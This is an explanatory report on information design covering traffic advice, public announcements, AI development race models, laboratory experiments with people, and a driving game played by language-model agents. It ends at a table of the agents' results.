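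The advice works because "safe" doesn't reveal whether the day is good. If drivers knew it was, they would all switch to the risky road. Each driver is better off on average than under full disclosure, although most of them know less.

Das, Kamenica and Mirka (2025, first version 2017), in *Reducing Congestion Through Information Design*, applied Bayesian persuasion to roads whose condition is uncertain and showed that well-chosen information can reduce congestion and raise welfare. Drivers might still settle on a different equilibrium from the one the planner intended. Koessler, Scarsini and Tomala (2021) showed that in congestion games with a convex potential, which include the road examples here, the planner can design the messages so that every equilibrium produces the intended traffic, but there is no such guarantee for bank runs.

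### Why uncertainty helps the planner

Koessler and colleagues also found that if drivers already know the state, advice can only lead them to an equilibrium they could have reached without it. The planner's influence therefore comes entirely from drivers' uncertainty.

In the example with the safe and risky roads, the planner can reach the optimum as long as at most eight days in nine are good. If 95% of days were good, a driver told to take the safe road would suspect that the risky road was clear and take that instead. For drivers to follow the advice, the planner would have to send about 68% of them to the risky road on good days instead of half, which would raise the average cost on those days from 0.75 to 0.78. If every day were good, advice would not reduce the average cost at all.

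Ambrogio and colleagues give an example in which drivers use both roads in every state. Travel time on one road is 2 plus its load. On the other, it is 1.8 plus its load, with an amount x added or subtracted at random. With full information, drivers switch roads until both take the same time, which is 2.4 + x/2 when x is added and 2.4 − x/2 when it is subtracted. The average is 2.4, the same as with no information. Ambrogio and colleagues prove that information leaves the average unchanged on any network if travel time rises linearly with traffic, the state changes only the fixed part of each road's travel time, and drivers use every route both with and without the information.

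The lowest average cost a planner could achieve is 2.395 − x²/8. By the obedience condition, private advice can achieve it if and only if x is at least 0.6. The planner wants an average of 45% of drivers on the first road, but only 40% would choose it on their own. When x is small, the advice gives the extra drivers too little information to make up for the slower road, but when x is large, it often steers them away from a bad delay, so it is worth following. *Optimal information in Bayesian routing games* likewise concludes that uncertainty makes the planner's task easier.

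The gain is modest, however. At x = 0.8, private advice lowers the average cost from 2.4 to 2.315, about 3.5%, compared with 12.5% in the example with the safe and risky roads. The general condition that Ambrogio and colleagues derive for reaching the optimum also covers only a limited class of networks, in which everyone has the same origin and destination, so it does not apply to a whole city.

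### Public announcements and school places

Officials often have to tell everyone the same thing, as a central bank does. Ui shows how to choose the precision of a public announcement in games like those Angeletos and Pavan studied, when people also pay for their own research. A more precise announcement makes the average choice vary more, because everyone responds to it, and brings individual choices closer together. Full disclosure is best if society gains enough from variation in the average choice, compared with the effect of differences between individuals. Silence is best if that variation does enough harm. In other cases, an announcement of limited precision can be better than either.

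When firms compete on quantity, disclosing nothing can produce the highest total profit if the cost of research rises steeply enough. Even then, full disclosure remains the cautious choice for an official who doesn't know that cost.

What is disclosed can matter as much as how precisely it is disclosed. Escobar and Montes (2025) study students who look into schools before ranking them in a central admissions system. A student who investigates and lists more schools reduces other students' chances at those schools, and those students respond by investigating more schools too. In equilibrium, they all search too much. An earlier version of the paper, Escobar and Montes (2024), explains why telling students exactly how many places there are is never the best policy. When students learn that places are scarce, they search even more. By contrast, information about which schools students are likely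 to prefer reduces congestion and raises welfare.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists information design among the promising ways to reduce the risks that arise when many AI agents interact.

### Keeping to the rule

Persuasion requires the designer to commit to a rule. The city with the warning sign wants the visitor to take the bus every day, so each morning it has a reason to light the sign however full the car park is. If she expects that, she learns nothing from a lit sign and always drives.

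Commitment is easier when the planner wants what is best for the drivers as a group. In the example with the safe and risky roads, the rule gives the advice the planner would want to give each day anyway, so the planner has no reason to break it. But if 95% of days are good, the planner does have a reason, because the rule requires sending 68% of drivers to the risky road and on any good day the planner would rather send half.

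A navigation company's incentives differ from the planner's. If one app gives the planner's advice and a rival shows the fastest road, drivers told to take the safe road on a good day would have done better with the rival. Each driver therefore has a reason to switch, and if everyone does, the average cost returns to 1.

### Leaks between drivers

Drivers can also undo private advice by comparing messages. Anyone who gets "safe" and meets a driver who got "risky" knows it is a good day. If a share s of the drivers who got "safe" on good days learn this and switch to the risky road, the average cost is 0.875 + s²/8.

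| Share who find out | Average cost |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.875 |
| 20% | 0.880 |
| 50% | 0.906 |
| 100% | 1.000 |

A few leaks do little harm, because the first drivers to switch gain almost as much as everyone else loses. If each driver compares messages with one other driver chosen at random, half of those who got "safe" on a good day find out, and a quarter of the gain is lost. A single post on a popular website could eliminate the entire gain.

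Tavafoghi and Teneketzis also find that perfect disclosure can increase congestion, and that imperfect public signals or coordinated private advice do better. They then ask how the planner should disclose information over time when drivers learn from what they observed on the roads earlier.

### Drivers who don't share the planner's beliefs

The obedience condition uses the planner's probabilities, but drivers may have different ones. In *Robust Information Design with Heterogeneous Beliefs in Bayesian Congestion Games*, Hu and Ferguson (2026) examine how far drivers' beliefs can differ from the planner's before drivers stop following advice.

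The city's warning sign fails if the visitor even slightly underestimates how often the car park is full. If she thinks it is full on 29% of days instead of 30%, she judges a lit sign to mean a 49% chance that it is full, and she drives in. Hu and Ferguson give a similar example, in which any difference in beliefs, however small, can make drivers disobey the advice. The advice about the safe and risky roads still works when beliefs are much less accurate. A driver advised to take the safe road does so unless she thinks more than eight days in nine are good, and the true figure is one in two.

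If the planner always sends drivers where they would go if they knew the state, none of them gains by disobeying, whatever they believe. But this produces the same traffic as full disclosure, so in the example it would bring the cost back to 1. The planner therefore has to trade off lower congestion against advice that drivers with a wider range of beliefs will follow. In simulations of networks with five parallel roads, Hu and Ferguson found that the average cost rose as they required the advice to work despite larger differences in belief. On some networks, no advice could meet the stricter requirements.

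Finding good advice can also take a lot of computation. With two roads and 30 drivers, there are more than a billion ways to assign a road to each driver, and a planner might want different assignments in each state. Models of large crowds avoid this by tracking only the share of drivers on each road. Even then, Hu and Ferguson's method for finding the advice with the largest guaranteed margin solves a separate optimisation problem for each pattern of recommendations. In the worst case, the number of patterns grows exponentially with the number of states and possible traffic splits.

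### Who takes the slow road?

On a good day, a driver who gets the message "safe" takes twice as long as one who gets "risky". Ambrogio and colleagues call a policy *fair* if all drivers with the same origin and destination have the same chance of receiving each message. Under a fair policy, each driver in the example gets the fast road on a quarter of all days and has an average travel time of 0.875.

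The city could reach the same average cost unfairly, by giving an accurate report to the same half of drivers every day and nothing to the rest. The informed half would take the risky road on good days, for an average cost of 0.75, while the others would always take the safe road, at a cost of 1. This applies Liu and colleagues' idea of a best share of informed drivers to a different pair of roads. The city would not have to secretly mix good days with bad, but the uninformed half would get none of the benefit, and any of them would gain by obtaining the report.

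A fair policy doesn't have to reach everyone. *Information Design for Regulating Traffic Flows under Uncertain Network State* (2019) considers travellers who have no access to the planner's signal or choose not to use it. The planner wants to keep traffic on one of two routes below a preferred limit, and gets the best achievable result once the share of travellers who receive the signal passes a threshold below 100%. In the example with the safe and risky roads, the threshold is one half, because the planner needs half of drivers to take the risky road on good days and drivers without advice stay on the safe one.

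### Tolls instead of secrecy

The underlying problem is that drivers ignore the delay they cause others, and a toll can correct it. As Liu and colleagues note, economists showed in 1956 that charging each driver for that delay leads to the best possible traffic.

In the example, the right toll on the risky road is 0.5. If the city publishes the state every day, drivers take the risky road on good days until its load plus the toll equals 1, which happens when half of them use it. The average travel cost is then 0.875, the same as with private advice. The toll works even when drivers know the state, so leaks, rival apps and unusual beliefs can't undermine it.

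With correct tolls, better public information can't raise the total travel cost, because the tolls align drivers' private incentives with the social interest. The same is true of the cases in which Angeletos and Pavan found better public information to be harmless.

With private advice, drivers keep the whole gain. With the toll, each driver's total cost, including the toll, is 1 every day, which is no better than with no information. The city collects the gain as revenue, which averages 0.125 per driver per day, and drivers benefit only if the city returns it or spends it on something they value.

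On Braess's network, a toll of 0.5 on the link would keep drivers off it even after a perfectly accurate report that it was open. Everyone's travel time would be 1.5, the same as if the city charged no toll and never mentioned the link.

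## Does knowing a rival's progress make a technology race more dangerous?

Competitors racing to build a dangerous technology, like drivers on a congested road, each ignore some of the harm they do to others, but usually nobody can charge them a toll for it. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled a race to build the first powerful AI and concluded that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and one another's capabilities.

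### A race in which safety costs speed

Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. It chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, and its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins. Its project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that hurts everyone. A team gets 1 if its own project succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's project succeeds, where e is the *enmity* between teams. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When µ is high, teams tend to differ a lot in capability, so cutting safety raises a team's chance of winning relatively little.

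With two teams, the winner's safety in equilibrium is as follows, up to a maximum of 1.

| What each team knows | Winner's safety |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | µ / (2e) |
| Only its own capability, x | x / (1 + e) |
| Both capabilities, which differ by Δ | Δ / e |

If nobody's capability is known, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing raises its expected payoff by se. But the cut also lowers that payoff by ε in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss are equal when s = µ/(2e).

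If both teams' capabilities are known, the weaker team can win only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety level. Its payoff would then be about s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s if it let the leader win. The leader can therefore raise its safety level to Δ/e before the weaker team has a reason to overtake it.

The table below shows the risk of disaster for three pairs of teams, and the average over all pairs, when e = 1 and µ = 2.

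| Capabilities | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own | Teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 and 1.8 | 0% | 5% | 90% |
| 1.2 and 0.2 | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| 0.3 and 0.2 | 0% | 85% | 90% |
| Average over all pairs | 0% | 33% | 42% |

A team that knows neither its own capability nor its rival's thinks it has an even chance of winning, and at these values it has no reason to cut safety. Once teams know their own capability, weak teams cut safety because they would probably lose otherwise. A weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When teams know both capabilities, the leader cuts safety whenever its rival is close behind, even if both are strong. Close races are more common than races between two weak teams, especially when µ is high.

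The extra knowledge makes everyone worse off in this example. Each team's average payoff is half the chance of avoiding disaster, so it falls from 0.5 to 0.33 and then to 0.29. Outsiders face the same rising risk of disaster.

But even in this model, more knowledge sometimes reduces the danger. When enmity (e) and µ are both 0.5, the average risk is 50% if teams know nothing, 78% if they know only their own capability and 67% if they know both. Halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 doubles the winner's safety when teams know both capabilities, because the weaker team is more willing to let the leader win. It raises the winner's safety by a third when teams know only their own. At an enmity of 0.5, knowing both capabilities is safer than knowing only one's own until µ reaches about 1.67.

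The safest condition, complete ignorance, is also hard to achieve. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was fairly close to it, because teams knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. A laboratory that tests its own systems every week can't return to complete ignorance, so the useful comparison for policy is between private and public knowledge.

### When the better team doesn't always win

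In that model, even the smallest lead guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. If two states have scores k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

exp(mk₁) / [exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)],

where m is the *decisiveness* of the race. At m = 0 the winner is random, and as m grows the result approaches the original model.

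Decisiveness matters most when two rivals know that they are equally capable. Their payoffs imply an equilibrium safety of 2/(em), again up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1, this gives:

| Decisiveness | Chance that a lead of 0.1 in score wins | Risk of disaster between known equals |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 0% |
| 5 | 62% | 60% |
| 10 | 73% | 80% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 100% |

When decisiveness is lower, luck matters more, and states that know they are equally capable have much less reason to cut safety. A state that knows only its own capability has to consider rivals of every strength, so its behaviour changes more slowly as decisiveness falls. Public knowledge also still lets a state far behind see that racing is pointless, which is its main advantage. In a simulation with an enmity of 0.9 and µ = 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge was safer than private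 knowledge when decisiveness was below about 6 and riskier when it was above. But the disadvantage doesn't keep growing as decisiveness rises. With the same enmity and µ but unlimited decisiveness, the original formulas give a risk of about 49% whether knowledge is public or private.

They suggest that decisiveness is low early in a new field and high near the end of a race, when everyone knows what remains to be done. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the range had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast how long the work would take. On this view, states should share what they know about capabilities early on and keep it private towards the end. But decisiveness is hard to measure, so states would find it difficult to know when to switch.

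The historical cases offer only loose support. In October 1957, Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". American officials believed they were far behind and built quickly. By 1961 they had learned that the United States had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite this as a case where private knowledge led a state that thought it was behind to take risks. They cite the launch of Sputnik, also in October 1957, as a case where public knowledge intensified a close race. Because the same two rivals illustrate opposite parts of the theory, it is hard to imagine a case that would have counted against it.

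### Seeing a rival hold back

In both models, each competitor chooses its safety only once, so nobody can reward a rival for slowing down. If competitors can react, observing a rival lets them respond when it slows down. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that develop a technology until they decide to stop for good. The risk of disaster continues as long as either firm is developing. Beyond some point, each firm would stop if its rival did. If each immediately sees when the other stops, neither goes past that point, because a firm that stops knows its rival will follow.

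If firms notice a rival's stop only after a delay, racing until disaster strikes can also be an equilibrium. Suppose a firm's profit grows by 20% a year while it develops and shrinks by 10% a year while its rival does, the risk of disaster is 25% a year, and firms discount future profits at 5% a year. Racing forever is worth 5 times current annual profit, while an immediate stop by both firms is worth 20 times. If one firm stops and the other takes a year on average to notice, stopping is worth 15 times current annual profit to the first firm. Stopping first is better than racing unless the average delay is longer than 15 years, or 3.75 years if firms discount at 20%, so with numbers like these, slow detection alone would rarely keep firms racing.

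The problem is harder when each firm thinks the other might never stop. Faster detection then reduces what a firm loses by stopping first, but it also reduces what the firm loses by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh find that at intermediate levels of trust, greater transparency can first eliminate the equilibrium in which both firms stop early, then restore it as detection becomes faster still.

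The question became practical in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up. The heads of other American AI companies soon supported him. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model firms that can speed up or slow down at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Firms race if the risk of disaster is low, but if it is high enough, each can hold back because it expects the other to do the same. Hidden internal systems make this restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Knowing a rival's capabilities therefore helps firms enforce restraint in this model, although it leads them to cut corners when they choose only once.

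In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants raced each other for at least five rounds. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps, but unsafe choices raised the player's own risk of a setback that could make them lose their winnings. Participants had roughly 80 to 90% higher odds of choosing unsafe development in the round after they saw the other player choose it. Players who were behind also chose it more often than players who were ahead.

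These results come from exploratory analyses of 338 participants, after the tests Fernández Domingos and Han had planned found no effect. The experiment also didn't compare players who could see their rival with players who couldn't, so it doesn't show whether secrecy would have led to safer choices. Openness can also help, since participants were more likely to switch to safe development after a rival had chosen it.

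### Warnings that reveal progress

A laboratory can also reveal its progress by accident. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model had found serious weaknesses in widely used software, and began helping defenders fix them. Competitors also learned from the announcement that such a model existed. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) studies this problem. The public record doesn't show whether the announcement changed any rival's plans, but the paper cites OpenAI's account of starting work on a famous mathematics problem within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

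In Ding's model, a laboratory with verified evidence of a danger can warn the public or stay silent. A warning helps defenders, but a rival may take it as a sign that the laboratory is ahead and speed up to catch it. If the lead were too large to close, the warning would discourage the rival instead. According to Ding, earlier race models, including that of Biais, Landier and Vives (2026), treat what rivals can see as fixed, whereas this model lets the laboratory choose what to reveal.

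In Ding's example, 70% of laboratories that find a danger are advanced, and the rival speeds up only if it thinks the laboratory is at least 60% likely to be advanced. Advanced laboratories have more to lose if the rival speeds up, so they stay silent more often. A warning lowers the probability of an accident by 3 percentage points, but if the rival speeds up, the probability rises by 4 points. The table shows what happens as a subsidy makes warning more valuable to the laboratory.

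| | Value of warning: 4 | Value of warning: 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories that warn, if they find a danger | 18% | 33% |
| Other laboratories that warn, if they find a danger | 28% | 50% |
| Chance that the rival speeds up after a warning | 61% | 100% |
| Change in accident probability (percentage points) | −0.024 | +0.077 |

The larger subsidy produces more warnings but makes accidents more likely. Without outside rewards, voluntary warnings always reduce the risk in this model, because the laboratory would also suffer from an accident and so warns only if the help to defenders outweighs the danger from a faster rival. Ding notes that this result may not hold if laboratories gain publicity from warnings, or if a warning protects a laboratory's own users while the rival's haste endangers other people.

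A confidential channel to defenders can remove most of the problem. Suppose laboratories in the first column could also report through a channel that the rival can't see and that helps defenders two-thirds as much as a public warning. Some advanced laboratories would use it, the rival would speed up after only 8% of public warnings, and the reduction in accident probability would grow from 0.024 to 0.159 percentage points. These figures are illustrative, not estimates for real laboratories.

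### Capabilities, safety practice and dangers

A transparency rule could require laboratories to disclose how capable their systems are, how carefully they work, or what dangers they have found. Armstrong and colleagues' result is about capabilities. In their model, when teams know both capabilities, each correctly predicts how carefully the other works, so publishing a safety audit would change nothing. This follows from the assumption that teams choose once and make no agreements.

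Information about a rival's safety practices becomes valuable when teams make agreements. Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.9 and 1.8, both know these figures, and their enmity is 0.5. In equilibrium the leader's safety is only 0.2, and the payoffs are 0.2 for the leader and 0.1 for its rival. If both promised full safety and kept to it, the leader would still win, and the payoffs would be 1 and 0.5. But the weaker team could then win by cutting its safety to just under 0.9, which would raise its payoff to almost 0.9. The leader therefore has reason to keep its promise only if it can check that its rival is doing the same.

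Knowing each other's capabilities can also help rivals reach a deal. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) add to Armstrong and colleagues' model a pledge that the winner will give part of its profits to good causes. The pledge makes losing less painful, so it acts like lower enmity. If the two teams above pledged half the profits to causes that each team regarded as only 20% as bad as a disaster, the leader's safety would rise from 0.2 to 0.36. Bova and colleagues find that firms are often willing to accept a wider range of pledges once they know one another's capabilities. *The IAEA Solution* describes another bargain, in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology.

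Secrecy has dangers that these race models leave out. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is harder to count than missiles or aircraft. Two states could go to war because each overestimates its own strength, and publishing capabilities might prevent that even if it made competitors in a close race less careful. An inspector who told each side only whether the other was keeping to an agreed limit could help both show restraint without revealing exactly how close the race was.

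## What have experiments with people found?

In models of overreaction and runs, people work out how others will respond to a signal, how others expect them to respond, and so on without end. Laboratory experiments can test whether real people reason this way, because the experimenter sets the payoffs and knows how precise each signal is.

### How much weight do people give a public signal?

In *Measuring Agents' Reaction to Private and Public Information* (2010), Cornand and Heinemann had 288 people in Strasbourg, mostly students, play a two-person version of Morris and Shin's beauty contest. In each round, a computer drew a secret number for each pair. Both players saw the same public hint, and each saw a private one. All the hints were equally precise, falling within 10 of the secret number. Each player then chose a number and lost more points the further it was from the secret number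 and from their partner's choice. Players changed partners every round and earned about €24 on average for 90 minutes.

Someone who cares only about being right should give the public hint a weight of 50%. The equilibrium weight on the public hint is 1/(2 − r), where r is again the weight on matching. The table gives the averages for the 12 main sessions, using the later rounds when r is above zero.

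| Weight on matching (r) | Equilibrium weight on public hint | Observed weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 49% |
| 0.25 | 57% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 56% |
| 1 | 100% | 77% |

People gave the public hint extra weight when they wanted to match each other, but when r was 0.25 or 0.5, the extra weight was only about a third of what the theory predicts. They came no closer to equilibrium with practice. In six further sessions, with the games in a different order, the weight on the public hint at r = 0.5 was 54%.

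When r is 1, only matching counts, and both players could match perfectly by copying the public hint. Having private hints as well lowered their scores. Players who saw only the public hint averaged 92 points out of 100, compared with 77 for players in the main sessions, who saw both. Groups that played the two-hint game last, after practising other versions, averaged 88. The public hint still helped a great deal, since players with only private hints averaged 10.

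### Why limited reasoning weakens the harm

Cornand and Heinemann also asked players to guess the secret number and then to guess their partner's guess. A sensible partner weights the public hint and a private hint, which you can't see, equally. Your best estimate of that private hint is your own estimate of the secret number, which also gives the public hint half the weight. Your guess about your partner's guess should therefore give the public hint a weight of 75%, but players who answered these questions early in the session gave it only 57%.

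The published version of the study, Cornand and Heinemann (2013), concludes that people underestimate how much a public signal reveals about others' beliefs. But this mistake only partly explains why players gave the signal less weight than theory predicts. In 22 of 24 groups, they gave it even less weight than the mistake would imply.

The rest may arise because people stop reasoning after a step or two. A "level-1" player ignores what her partner will do and gives the public hint its justified weight. A "level-2" player responds as if her partner were at level 1, a "level-3" player as if her partner were at level 2, and so on towards equilibrium. At r = 0.5, a level-2 player would give the public hint a weight of 62.5%, still more than the average player did.

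Reasoning only a few steps ahead greatly affects welfare. In the earlier investor example, with r = 0.75 and a bulletin one-eighth as precise as private research, the loss was 1 without the bulletin and 1.33 with it. These results would be different if the investors reasoned only a few steps.

| Investors' reasoning | Weight on bulletin | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 11% | 0.89 |
| Level 2 | 19% | 0.94 |
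| Level 3 | 23% | 1.03 |
| Unlimited (equilibrium) | 33% | 1.33 |

The bulletin helps level-2 investors and barely hurts level-3 ones. Level-2 investors never give a public signal more than 1 + r times its justified weight, and since r is below 1, they stay under the factor of two at which a signal becomes worse than none. Cornand and Heinemann prove that more public precision always reduces these investors' loss. It can harm level-3 investors, but only if private signals are at least five times as precise as the public one.

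If matching others' actions benefits the group as well as the individual, limited reasoning can instead make private information harmful. Level-2 players rely too much on their private signals, and more precise signals increase this overreliance.

### Poor signals get too much weight

*The Predominant Role of Signal Precision in Experimental Beauty Contests* (Baeriswyl and Cornand, 2015) found that people misjudge a signal's precision, although the argument about limited reasoning assumes they judge it correctly. In the experiment, 108 people in Lyon played in groups of six. Private signals were always within 10 of the true number, while public signals were within 5, 10 or 20. Players first estimated the true number and then played a beauty contest with the same signals. The table gives the weights on the public signal, with the contest figures for groups whose r was 0.85.

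| Largest public error | Estimate: correct weight | Estimate: observed | Contest: equilibrium | Contest: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 72% | 98% | 86% |
| 10 | 50% | 51% | 87% | 75% |
| 20 | 10% | 36% | 41% | 61% |

People gave good public signals too little weight and poor ones too much, even when they had no need to match anyone else. The economists Dale and Morgan found in 2012 that people rely too heavily on an inaccurate public signal. Baeriswyl and Cornand point out that the 2012 experiment didn't ask for a separate estimate of the true number, so it couldn't show how much of the over-reliance came from misjudging the signal and how much from wanting to match others.

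This finding weakens the reassuring conclusion about level-2 reasoning, because the harm Morris and Shin describe arises when the public signal is poor. With a largest error of 20, the public signal's error variance is four times that of a private signal. Anyone who always gives it a weight above 40% is less accurate on average than someone who ignores it. Players gave it 61% when r was 0.85 and 48% when r was 0.5. If they had used those weights in every round, their average squared error would have been 64% larger than without the signal when r was 0.85, and 19% larger when r was 0.5. In equilibrium with r = 0.5, they would have given it only about 17%. Their earnings may not have suffered, however, since the game also paid them for matching each other's choices.

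### When people choose how much to learn

In *Biases in Information Choice and its Use* (Szkup and Trevino, 2025), players could buy a more precise private signal before a two-person beauty contest. The paper compares this game with a version in which each person only had to estimate the state. In both, many people bought more precision than was worth the cost.

People used their signals roughly as Bayes' rule requires when they acted alone, but relied too much on private signals when they also had to match a partner. They did so even when the partner was a computer that they knew would play optimally, so doubts about the other player's rationality were not the cause. The overreliance shrank drastically when Szkup and Trevino told players the best estimate of their partner's private signal. People therefore seem to make this mistake because they have trouble working out what their partner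 probably knows.

Relying too much on private signals barely affected players' payoffs, which may be why they didn't learn to stop. Buying too much precision, however, was costly. Players bought less precision when the public signal was better, as theories of crowding out predict. But Szkup and Trevino suggest that central banks may face less severe trade-offs than those theories imply, because people seem inclined to acquire and use too much private information.

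### Two ways to reduce overreaction

To limit overreaction, a central bank could tell only some people its news, or tell everyone in ambiguous terms that each person interprets a little differently. Baeriswyl and Cornand (2012), in *Reducing overreaction to central banks' disclosures*, showed that these methods are equivalent in theory and tested them on 126 people in groups of seven. Players cared much more about matching each other than about being right (r = 0.85). The table covers the 12 groups whose public and private signals were equally precise.

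| Who sees the public signal | Predicted average weight | Observed | Average points per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven, clearly | 87% | 68% | 306 |
| Five of the seven | 50% | 48% | 171 |
| All seven, each with some private noise | 50% | 50% | 180 |

Both methods reduced the weight to about 50%, the level that accuracy justifies. The published version, *Reducing overreaction to central banks' disclosures* (2014), reports that overreaction fell by less than the theory predicts. People in these groups overreacted less than predicted to begin with, so there was less overreaction to reduce.

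But both methods also cut earnings by more than 40%. The theory also predicts a large drop, because this game rewards players for agreeing, and a clear public signal helps them agree. Reducing overreaction raises welfare only where agreement has little value to the group, as in Morris and Shin's original model. Limiting the audience also made earnings unequal. The five players who saw the signal gained an average of 270 points a round, while the two who did not see it lost an average of 75. Baeriswyl and Cornand prefer ambiguity because of this inequality and because news rarely stays within a chosen audience.

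Limited reasoning weakens the case for restricting the audience of a public signal, even in the original model. According to Cornand and Heinemann, restricting the audience can help level-2 players only if the public signal is less than about three-quarters as precise as a private one.

### Does public information make attacks unpredictable?

In the theory of runs, public information can let the same facts lead to either calm or panic. Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2002), in *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture*, tested this on 345 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona, who earned roughly €14 to €22 each on average, depending on the session. Groups of 15 chose between a safe payment and an attack that paid Y points if enough of them joined and nothing otherwise. (The instructions avoided the word "attack" and called the options A and B.)

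A higher Y represented a weaker economy, so it raised the reward and reduced the number of attackers needed. At Y = 50, most sessions required eight attackers. In 13 sessions everyone saw Y, and in 12 each person saw only a private estimate within 10 of Y. The table shows the value of Y above which attacks succeeded, for first-time players in the more common version of the game.

| Safe payment | Public: possible in theory | Public: observed | Private: predicted | Private: observed |
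|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 to 76 | 40.5 | 41.8 | 44.2 |
| 50 | 50 to 76 | 52.8 | 66.0 | 54.7 |

Groups with public information did not settle on very different thresholds or swing between calm and panic, though the theory allows both. Their thresholds varied about as much from group to group as those of groups with private information. Each session had two stages with different safe payments. A single value of Y cleanly separated failed attacks from successful ones in 24 of the 26 stages with public information, compared with 9 of the 24 stages with private information. The published version, *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (2004), reports that thresholds were about equally predictable under both conditions.

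In the groups with public information, people behaved much as if they assumed that each other person would attack with a probability of two-thirds, and attacked if attacking would then pay. This rule predicts thresholds of 40 and 52, which are close to those observed. But Heinemann and colleagues chose the two-thirds to fit their data, so the close match is not an independent test of the rule.

Public information did consistently lower the threshold, by about 2.5, which made a successful attack about 3 percentage points more likely. The attackers earned more, while a government defending a currency peg would have been worse off. A firm that depends on many lenders may instead benefit, because the risky choice for its lenders is to keep lending, which pays only if enough others do the same. Better coordination would therefore prevent a run. Heinemann and colleagues accordingly recommend that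 firms give all their lenders the same precise information.

The experiment is less reassuring about real panics. Each group stayed together for 16 rounds of ten decisions and saw the results after every round, so its members could learn what to expect from one another, practice that depositors in a bank run don't have. The experiment also compared perfect public information with noisy private information, whereas the theory's most delicate predictions concern people whose public and private information are both noisy.

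### Advice for the common good

In theory, information design can outperform full disclosure if people follow advice that hides part of the truth. Dasgupta, Fiala and Mol (2024), in *For the 'Greater Good'*, tested such a policy online with 2,600 people. Participants were unsure how much they would personally gain from each action, and the policy recommended actions to maximise the group's welfare.

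Dasgupta and colleagues had shown that, in theory, the policy would still work if people were risk-averse, updated their beliefs incorrectly or cared about others. But in the experiment, it did no better than telling everyone the full facts. One experiment can't rule out that better-designed advice could work, but the result suggests that the obedience condition is not enough to predict what people will do.

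### Choosing between two roads

*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports on a driving game played by 240 people in 12 groups of 20. Each day, everyone chose between two identical roads. A trip took 20 minutes plus 80 times the share of drivers on the chosen road, so an even split would give everyone a 60-minute trip. If all 20 tossed coins, chance imbalances would raise the average to 62 minutes.

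Six groups saw the previous day's travel times on both roads. The other six saw a tip naming the road that had been less crowded, followed by a warning that many drivers were likely to switch to it. All 12 groups stayed close to an even split, although such messages could have sent everyone to the same road. Ezaki and colleagues note that people in earlier experiments often came close to balance too, partly because they choose differently and partly because they learn. But shared information can also make drivers respond in unison, so traffic swings from one road to the other.

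The experiment shows that people can cope with a public message about congestion, but it did not test whether better information shortens or lengthens their trips. Every group received a report, and the roads never changed. To test the snow-closure example, an experiment would have to vary the accuracy of reports about a road that is sometimes closed, on a network where opening that road slows everyone down.

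### From the laboratory to markets

The beauty contest experiments show that people give a public signal extra weight because others can see it. They can't show how large the effect is among professional investors, because it depends largely on two numbers the experimenters chose: the relative precision of the signals and r, the weight the payoff formula gives to matching other players. In *Public information and the concern for coordination*, Boun My, Cornand and Dos Santos Ferreira let players decide how much to care about matching, but a trader's bonus or a fund manager's fear of losing clients may create different incentives.

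The players were also mostly students, who earned around €20 for an hour or two and received clear feedback after every round. Professionals have more at stake and more experience, so they might reason further about one another and come closer to the harmful equilibrium. They may also be better at recognising a poor signal, which would help them avoid the mistake that reduced accuracy the most in Lyon.

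## What happens when AI systems share the same information?

In Ezaki and colleagues' driving game, groups of people kept two roads close to balance, partly because they responded to the same message in different ways. *AI agents* are programs that leave their decisions to an AI system, here a language model of the kind behind chatbots. Their responses may lack this variety, because thousands of agents can run on copies of the same model.

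### Fifty drivers with one model

Ezaki and colleagues also ran the game with 50 agents, all using the model GPT-5.4 mini. As before, trips take 60 minutes if the drivers split evenly and 100 if they all choose the same road. Each agent saw its own road and travel time for the previous five days, along with one of four kinds of daily broadcast. They did ten 60-day runs with each kind.

| Daily broadcast | Median travel time (minutes) | What the agents did |
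|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | Nearly all changed roads every day |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 71 | About 70% took the road that had been less crowded |
| A tip naming the less crowded road | 64 | Split fairly evenly |
| The tip, plus a warning that many drivers would follow it | 95 | About 96% used the same road |

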